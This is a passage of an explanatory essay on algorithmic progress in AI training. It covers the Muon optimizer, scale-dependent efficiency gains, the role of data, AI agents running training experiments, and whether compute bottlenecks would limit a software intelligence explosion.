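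Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the run had no sudden jumps in error, and lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the other models trained with Muon. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used Muon for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10^25 FLOP by the short formula, more than two million times the compute of that first speedrun.

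Using Muon to train large models took work on large clusters. Muon needs each weight matrix in one piece, but the usual software for large models splits matrices across many chips. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck. Older versions of the training software happened to keep most matrices whole, and Kimi K2's many small sub-networks kept the matrices small. Moonshot also divided the model among chips in a way that spread out Muon's extra calculations with little communication between chips. *Dion3* proposes a version of Muon that depends less on these conditions.

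Estimates of the gain from Muon range from 1.3-fold in the speedrun to 2-fold in Moonshot's tests, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), which argues that Moonshot set AdamW's learning rate too low. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) finds that Muon alone saves only about 10% of the tokens on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, while a modified version gives a 20–30% speedup. Several developers have adopted Muon, which is good evidence that it helps, but the popular claim that it halves the compute is probably exaggerated.

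### Letting AI agents run the small experiments

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training code, runs it for five minutes on one GPU, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. VentureBeat reports that the agent completed 126 experiments in one night. In a longer session, it tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. These changes cut the time a larger model took to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Fortune (2026) notes that this model was still fairly small.

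Five minutes on an H100 at 35% of peak is about 10^17 FLOP, so 700 such runs, including the failures, would take about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. That is less than twice the compute of the transformer's reported experiments, though an 11% saving is a much smaller advance than the transformer.

AI agents have also contributed to the speedrun. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight attempts by making the existing calculations run faster on the GPU. Two other AI systems had already reduced the time by about 1% each.

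Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the most thorough test. The coding agents Codex and Claude Code worked for about two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They could change only the optimizer and related settings. The best human entry needed 2,990 steps, and Claude Code got this down to 2,930.

Together the agents made about 10,000 small runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips and achieved a reduction of 2%. At 35% of peak speed, they used about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than six times the median for the measurable innovations in Barnett's catalog.

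The agents mostly tuned and combined methods that people had already posted. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the starting point. The agents also abandoned some promising directions too early, for example after testing a new optimizer without first adjusting the learning rate. Prime Intellect regards the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

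### Ideas that are expensive from the start

Some recent work addresses problems that arise only in large training runs. Developers with many chips want to use very large batches to keep each chip busy between updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) trained models at Nvidia with batches of up to 100 million tokens, about 4,000 times the original transformer's. AdamW's results got worse at that size, while Muon and SOAP, a related method, kept working well.

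SOAP first had to be fixed because the error jumped with very large batches. SOAP rotates each gradient into directions that it estimates from earlier gradients, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. The jumps occurred when these directions lagged behind the current gradients. Khona and colleagues removed them by recalculating the directions at every step and improving how SOAP estimates them.

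They tested the optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, using datasets of 1 and 3 trillion tokens. Training their 8-billion-parameter model once on a trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 10,000 times as much as the first speedrun with Muon. Much of this compute is needed to study their question, since 10,000 steps with batches of 100 million tokens use a trillion tokens. Training even the speedrun's tiny model on that many tokens would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

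A problem found in large models can sometimes be studied without a large training run. DeepSeek-V4 uses a new form of residual connection that carries several parallel signals past each layer and lets the network learn how to mix them. An earlier version often became unstable in networks with many layers. If the mixing makes a signal just 10% stronger at each layer, the signal grows about 300-fold over 60 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* prevents this by requiring the matrix of mixing weights to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to 1, so that mixing can't amplify the signals overall. Training a network with many layers doesn't have to take much compute. In 2016, a 1,001-layer ResNet was trained in 27 hours on two GPUs. A small group might therefore have been able to find both the problem and the remedy.

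## Can a small experiment show that an idea will work at scale?

A small experiment can often show that an idea helps, but it is much less reliable for estimating how much the idea will help in a large model. The transformer already beat older networks in runs of about 10^15 FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the compute in AlexNet's main training run. Its lead then grew with compute, by an amount nobody could have predicted from a single small test. The advantage of some other ideas has shrunk as compute grew, and some of the best-known cases are still disputed.

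### A gain that changes with compute

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. For language models, performance usually means the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its gain is 3.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain from an innovation as a function of compute, f(C), whereas most estimates treat it as a single number. A model trained with the old method and C FLOP performs as well as one trained with the new method and C / f(C) FLOP. If f is the same at every C, the innovation is scale-invariant, and a test at any size will measure the gain. If f changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a test measures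 the gain only at the size tested.

Loss tends to fall along a power law as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves to a modern transformer and to an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017:

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is never fully predictable. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain:

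f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200

| LSTM's compute, FLOP | Loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss, FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.8 | 2.7 × 10^14 | 3.7 |
| 10^17 | 4.8 | 7.4 × 10^15 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 4.0 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 49 |
| 10^21 | 3.5 | 5.6 × 10^18 | 180 |
| 10^23 | 3.0 | 1.6 × 10^20 | 650 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6. If the two exponents were equal, every row would show the same gain. The curves cross near 10^13 FLOP, and below that point the LSTM would perform better.

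### How far the small runs reached

These curves come from tiny networks, transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, each trained on 40 tokens per parameter. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. The largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP by the short formula, so the last three rows of the table are extrapolations well beyond the data.

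Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. The 29-fold gain also seems to involve some extrapolation, because the fits place it at around 10^18 FLOP for the LSTM.

Most of the lead came from the transformer's original design, not from later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer with four features changed back to roughly their 2017 form, and the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. The older design would therefore have been about six times as efficient as the LSTM at the same loss. One of the P100 cards used in 2017, running at a third of its peak speed, could have trained a transformer to that loss in about five minutes. The 2017 team could have seen almost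 at once that the transformer was better, but not that its lead would grow to 77-fold or more.

Small experiments may not show an idea's promise on every task. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study of speech models in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes. A team that had first tested transformers on small speech models might have dropped them.

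Gundlach and colleagues tested the refinements separately on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalizing the input to each block instead of its output raised efficiency by a factor of 1.87, and replacing the original sine and cosine codes with rotary embeddings raised it by a factor of 1.44. SwiGLU, a newer function for the fully connected layers, raised it by a factor of 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. AdamW was 1.67 times as efficient as well-tuned SGD.

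These gains don't multiply. Multiplying the separate gains from the retro transformer's four features predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. The same calculation for the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer predicts 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one feature from a finished design can likewise make that feature look more valuable than it was when first added.

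### How much the extrapolation can bear

The small measured gains are hard to reconcile with an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold, which is much closer. That total includes a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

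The total depends heavily on the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, and the altered curve still passed through the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, the range is 17 to 2.16 million, but those curves no longer match the small runs, so the narrower range is the fairer test. Epoch AI objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Better tuning of LSTMs could also narrow the gap, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs.

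An even clearer case of a gain that small runs would miss came from correcting how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Under a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from switching to the newer rule is a factor of 1.0 at 10^19 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 7.3 at 10^23. A comparison at 10^19 FLOP would therefore have shown no difference between the two rules.

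The formula depends on the 2022 rule being exactly right, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't prove its size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because finding it required a series of large runs.

The gain from mixtures of experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2-fold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10^20. These estimates differ too much for either to give a reliable forecast.

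### Did the largest advances need large experiments?

Sanderson and colleagues classified seven innovations by whether most of the benefit appears only with a lot of compute. They classed the transformer, mixtures of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention has all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

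They then tested five of the seven on small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps. The table gives each innovation's compute-equivalent gain over a baseline without it.

| Innovation | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
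| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last three combined | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, concludes in the guest post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent ideas.

The transformer doesn't fit that claim. Its reported translation runs together took less than 1% of the compute of the largest run of the preceding year, and the mixture-of-experts translator of 2017 was also far below the frontier. Unreported work would raise both totals, but there is no sign that either idea needed a record-sized run. Josephson's point about later validation is stronger, because only much larger models could confirm that the transformer's advantage would last over a millionfold increase in compute.

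Even the transformer's 20- to 50-fold gain in the study comes from the translation scores in the original 2017 paper. That figure is based on comparing single transformers with ensembles of older networks, which exaggerates the difference. The base transformer used about one-seventh as much training compute as a single GNMT network for translation into German. Both comparisons rely on transformer runs of about 10^19 FLOP or less, so they can't show that the benefit required more compute than that.

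The new experiments add little. Sanderson and colleagues left out the transformer and mixtures of experts, the two largest gains on their list, and their two model sizes differ only about twofold. Even so, the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent ideas fell by almost half between the smaller model and the larger one. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the study's definition, but both are listed below 1 in the table.

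Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs now count as frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at the leading companies may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair point about who can do the work, but it weakens the original claim considerably, since such experiments are still far smaller than a frontier run.

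The disagreement is about whether the gain changes predictably. Small experiments can predict a gain that grows with compute if runs at several small sizes reveal the trend. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the transformer diverge clearly within the range they tested, so a team with eight GPUs could have forecast that the transformer's lead would widen, though the forecast could have been off by a factor of about ten in either direction.

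Some ideas may show no useful trend in small experiments. Forethought suggests reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as an example. The method strengthens whatever led to a correct answer, so a model that almost never solves a problem learns almost nothing. Several studies have found that small models level off far below larger ones, but nobody has measured the method's gain at different amounts of compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

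### Multi-query attention and the cost of long texts

Josephson presents multi-query attention as a typical case of an idea whose benefit appeared only in large models. When a transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and the chip must reread them for every new token. Multi-query attention shares one set of keys and values among all the heads, which divides the size of this store by the number of heads.

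In the original transformer's decoder, which has six layers, eight heads per layer, and keys and values of 64 numbers each, every token adds 6,144 numbers to the stored keys and values. At two bytes per number, a 30-token sentence takes less than half a megabyte. In a model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each, a 100,000-token text takes about 262 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold. If all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values, the same text takes about 4 gigabytes.

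The benefit was measurable from the start. Sanderson and colleagues quote Noam Shazeer's original 2019 tests on English–German translation, in which the time to produce a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Translation quality hardly changed, at 28.5 BLEU compared with 28.4, and training was no faster. The saving mattered more later, as models grew and people gave them longer texts. The memory saving can be calculated by multiplication, without training a large model.

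The effect on quality was harder to predict. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, multi-query attention made long texts practical but performed somewhat worse than the original design at the same text length. Grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values within groups of heads, and DeepSeek's latent attention later recovered most of the lost quality.

### Do better optimizers lose their lead?

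Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing new methods report significantly larger gains than later comparisons by other groups. Researchers have scrutinized optimizers most closely, and they disagree about whether the gains persist in larger models.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* compares AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, the researchers tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until further changes stopped helping. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for Muon and SOAP the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size Muon no longer beat AdamW on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. Curves fitted to these runs predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 20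 tokens per parameter.

Many earlier claims of a twofold speed-up came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The optimizer Sophia was introduced with a claimed twofold speed-up, but it showed no significant advantage on models with fewer than half a billion parameters. Sophia's original code hadn't fully shuffled the training data, which made AdamW work best at an unusually low learning rate.

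In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) think poor tuning also explains the fading gains. The best learning rate changes differently for each optimizer as a network gets wider. Qiu and colleagues derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without them, the advantage quickly disappeared.

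Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference in compute of about:

0.02 / 0.05 = 40%

A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore wipe out the whole advantage of a better optimizer. It can also create an apparent advantage if only the baseline has the wrong rate.

Larger runs are evidence against the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters. Muon and SOAP kept their lead over AdamW in the Nvidia experiments of Khona and colleagues, whose largest model used 8 billion of its 72 billion parameters for each token. A version of SOAP did slightly better than Muon. Unlike the prediction, however, these experiments used very large batches and far more than 20 training tokens per parameter. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* itself reports that the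 advantage grows with the amount of data. The gain probably survives at 7 billion parameters, but nobody has established how large it is.

An optimizer that does better in pretraining may not produce a better model after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that models pretrained with Muon did better after fine-tuning when the pretraining data was small, but models pretrained with AdamW did better beyond a certain amount of data. The switch happened at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Li and colleagues link the reversal to the gap between the correct answer's score and the wrong answers' scores, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. A wide gap keeps the correct answer on top when fine-tuning disturbs the outputs. In a short test that measured only the loss before fine-tuning, Muon would look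 better and the reversal would not appear.

### When the improvement is in the data

All these comparisons hold the training data fixed, but developers have also improved their data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI finds this plausible. It guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a roughly millionfold reduction in compute, yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent ideas both help explain the discrepancy, but doubts that they explain all of it.

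Patel and Han (2026) tested the argument directly in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, because losses on different collections of text can't be compared. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, while the same switch in recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

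These gains also overlap. Multiplied together, they would come to 44-fold, but Patel and Han's figure for both changes together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The uncertainty is larger than the published error bars because some of the models were sensitive to their learning rate, which Patel and Han tuned only to a limited extent.

If these results are roughly right, estimates based on the history of released models attribute to algorithms gains that came from data. Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 excludes data and is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. A 12-fold gain from data would more than account for the difference, although the 12-fold figure covers different years and comes from models far smaller than those of 2023.

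Patel and Han warn that a test at 10^19 FLOP can understate the value of the work on models. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting it into memory, and a test that small can't measure this benefit. They also expect better data to matter less in large models, which can learn from good text and are harmed less by poor text.

Studies of filtering support that expectation. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), keeping only about 10% of a collection of captioned web images helped at low compute. After 450 million training examples, the unfiltered collection did better, because the model trained on the filtered set had seen each example about 32 times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough compute, large language models do best with no filter at all and benefit from text that developers would normally discard.

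A developer may still be able to predict the best filter from smaller runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) fits a rule for one large collection in which the share of text worth keeping grows with compute, C, as C^0.25. By that rule, a developer should keep the best 3% at 10^19 FLOP and the best 30% at 10^23. For another collection, the exponent is only 0.14 and the best share at 10^23 FLOP is 10%, so a developer would have to repeat the small runs for each new source of text.

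## Would the ideas have come without growing compute?

AlexNet could hardly have appeared ten years earlier, because its main training run would have taken about three years on a good 2002 processor. The transformer depended less on newer hardware, since its smaller version would have taken 11 days to train on AlexNet's two gaming cards. AI systems may soon do much of the research on a limited stock of chips, and their progress will depend on whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute. The main attempt to measure this produced opposite results from the same data.

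### Sutskever and Patel on the transformer

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and later co-founded OpenAI, thinks research needs some compute but not the largest amount. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a new era of research would again take tremendous amounts of compute. Sutskever answered that people had good ideas in the 1990s, but their computers allowed only very small demonstrations, which convinced no one. Compute has since grown so much, he said, that proving an idea may not take much more of it. He said that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, equivalent to about two of today's. The transformer paper describes one machine with eight GPUs. Sutskever added that more compute does help in building the best system.

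Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, could tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer without the compute of its larger rivals. Sutskever said the company had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone.

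Sutskever is right about the discovery of the transformer, and Patel is right about the later confidence in it. Patel's question about the 50 ideas is harder to answer because some good ideas may show no useful trend in small tests.

### What Sutskever wrote in 2017

Sutskever had put much more weight on large experiments eight years earlier. On June 12, 2017, the month the transformer paper appeared, he wrote to Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman that "95% of progress comes from the ability to run big experiments quickly." He thought running many experiments side by side was much less useful. OpenAI (2024) published the email, along with some others from its early years, in response to a lawsuit by Musk, its former co-chair.

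In the past, he explained, a large cluster could run more experiments but couldn't finish a single large one any sooner, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. New methods had recently let researchers combine hundreds of GPUs in one experiment, so the smallest cluster a group needed to compete had grown 10- to 100-fold.

The 95% is Sutskever's impression, and in the same email he asked for ten times as many GPUs within one or two months. In February 2016 he had written that powerful ideas come from top people and that massive clusters "play a less important role." By 2025 he was defending a company with less compute than its rivals. These views can be consistent, since the hardware and software changed, but each also suited his needs at the time.

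In a July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that AI breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. He reasoned that researchers lose track of what they were testing if a run takes longer, and choose a bigger model if it takes less time. By this reasoning, faster hardware leads to larger experiments instead of shorter ones.

The landmark papers fit only loosely with the idea that researchers' patience limits the size of an experiment. AlexNet trained for five to six days, dropout's ImageNet network for four, the big transformer for three and a half, and ResNet-152 for probably about 16. Adam's largest run would have taken minutes. But the four long runs support the idea, because they differ nearly 60-fold in compute and less than fivefold in duration.

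### Does the compute have to be in large runs?

Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* attributes about 45% of progress in image classification to more compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. It compares about a hundred image models using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors.

Readers of the study disagreed about what would happen if compute stopped growing. One argued that algorithmic progress uses a lot of compute, but in many small runs. This reader said that people who improve transformers mostly run small experiments and extrapolate, so a ban on larger training runs would slow them very little. Another replied that the study compares models after the fact and can't show what caused the better algorithms. This second reader argued that compute causes algorithmic progress because researchers need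 trial and error to find out which ideas work. If so, the compute of a single run is only a lower bound on what an advance required, and algorithmic progress would stall if compute stopped growing.

The two readers were partly discussing different policies. The first had in mind a limit on the largest runs while chips kept getting cheaper, not a freeze on all compute. Company spending supports both views, since most of the money for research compute goes to work other than final training runs. A limit on final runs alone would leave most of that work untouched, while a limit on total compute would restrict it too. The 45% attributed to algorithms doesn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody knows how much of it researchers would have achieved with fewer experiments.

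### AlexNet on the computers of 2002

A good processor of about 2002 might have managed 5 GFLOP/s, or 5 billion operations per second. That speed is an assumption, but it gives a rough idea of how long AlexNet's headline run would have taken:

5 × 10^17 FLOP / (5 × 10^9 FLOP/s) = 10^8 s ≈ 3.2 years

The table does the same for other experiments and compares the result with AlexNet's two graphics cards running at a third of their peak speed. The comparison doesn't account for memory limits or the poor efficiency of very small networks.

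| Experiment | FLOP | One processor of 2002 | AlexNet's two cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, both MNIST networks | 3.6 × 10^12 | 12 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Adam, CIFAR-10 network | 6 × 10^14 | 33 hours | 10 minutes |
| Dropout, smallest MNIST network | 1.4 × 10^15 | 3 days | 22 minutes |
| Residual connections, four CIFAR-10 networks | 1.6 × 10^16 | 5 weeks | 4 hours |
| AlexNet, headline run | 5 × 10^17 | 3 years | 5.5 days |
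| Transformer, base model | 9.8 × 10^17 | 6 years | 11 days |
| Transformer, big model | 9.6 × 10^18 | 61 years | 15 weeks |
| ResNet-152 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 66 years | 16 weeks |

The long-run trend in training compute implies that training AlexNet in 2002 would have taken about six months instead of three years. The two estimates agree if a team had six or seven such processors and could make them work together perfectly on one network. It is doubtful that a team could have done this, given how little Google got out of 16,000 processor cores ten years later.

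A larger cluster in 2002 would have helped less than it seems, because it would have allowed more experiments but not faster ones, a distinction Sutskever draws. Krizhevsky's year of tuning left time for at most 66 full runs on his two cards. A hundred processors in 2002 could have trained 66 versions side by side, but each run would have taken three years. Tuning uses the result of one experiment to choose the next, so three rounds would have taken almost ten years. The team would also have lacked the photographs, because ImageNet didn't exist yet.

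LeCun's networks of the 1990s already had much the same structure as AlexNet. Training AlexNet took little compute by 2012 standards, but more than researchers could get in 2002.

In 2002, however, a patient researcher could have run the tests in the first four rows of the table, yet the ideas came 10 to 13 years later. One likely reason is that dropout and residual connections solve problems of large or very deep networks. Few people had such networks in 2002, so few would have looked for solutions. But far fewer people worked on neural networks then, which may explain the delay just as well.

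If hardware had stopped improving in 2012 and every researcher had kept two gaming cards, the base transformer could still have set its German translation record after 11 days of training. All 22 reported translation runs would have taken about 14 months. Training Llama 3.1 405B on the same cards would have taken more than a million years, so the field could have found the transformer without learning how far it would scale.

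DeepSeek is a recent example of research with limited chips, since US export controls restricted its access to the best hardware. Josephson notes that the final run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on faster chips. DeepSeek made up for some of the shortage with better algorithms, but Josephson adds that the most useful of these work best in large models. DeepSeek was also short of compute only by recent standards. At 35% of peak speed, the V3 run took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, several hundred thousand times as much as the big transformer.

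### How well can researchers replace compute?

If AI systems take over AI research, the number of researchers could grow much faster than the number of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models could produce about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, a model used about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a day. At that rate, the chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. By comparison, a leading AI company employs thousands of people in research.

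AI systems could improve AI software, which would make the next systems better at research, and so on. If progress kept accelerating this way without any new hardware, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper and wages stay the same, a company with σ = 1 buys ten times as much compute per researcher, while a company with σ = 0 doesn't change the ratio. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1, meaning that plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if σ is below 1, meaning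 that the scarce one limits how much the company can produce.

A common formula for research output, F, from compute K and labor L is:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labor. If ρ is negative and compute stays at 1, L^ρ approaches zero as labor grows without limit, so output can't rise above γ^(1/ρ). The table uses γ = 0.5.

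| ρ | σ | Speed of progress with 1,000 times the labor | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | no limit |

A small change in σ near 1 therefore makes an enormous difference in the long run, but a much smaller one at first.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

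Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that algorithms of quality A improve at the rate:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here θ is a constant, φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ adjusts for duplicated work. If σ is below 1, progress with fixed compute explodes only if φ is above 1. But then a constant number of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When σ is above 1, progress with fixed compute explodes if φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible.

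They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. In the baseline version, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. Another version replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute of its largest models, and σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor adds almost nothing without more experiments.

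The difference comes from prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if it could replace labor. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments near their size became more expensive. By that measure, companies spent a larger share of their money on the input whose price had risen most, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

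The data aren't good enough to choose between the two. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. The research compute figures are the weakest, because Whitfill and Wu had one press report for one company and assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same in every year. With training compute held fixed, only headcount can vary, so the −0.10 shows how headcount moved with prices and is not separate evidence about experiments. The baseline is also doubtful, because accounting for training compute completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct.

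### Davidson's case against a bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that σ may be below 1 but thinks it is close to 1. Economic studies of labor and capital give values of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. A study of US manufacturing found a σ of 0.7, which, if it applied to AI research, would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed. Davidson finds such a low ceiling implausible because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could choose better experiments, stop bad ones early, optimize every part of the software and run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

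He also doubts that the economic estimates apply. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed about twofold, but AI could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies learn to reorganize work around whichever input is plentiful. A company with fast AI researchers might do that in weeks.

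Davidson's argument about experiments is the most relevant to the history of deep learning. More efficient algorithms let a developer run more experiments of the same capability on the same chips. A skeptic could say that only experiments near the size of frontier runs matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

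Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI systems will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Bottlenecks would then matter mostly in the later stages, as the table above also suggests.

The weak point is the ceiling of six or 32 times, because no one has measured how much faster a laboratory gets with many more researchers and the same chips. Davidson rejects the low values of ρ largely because they imply ceilings he finds too low, a judgment based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

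### What changed in 2026

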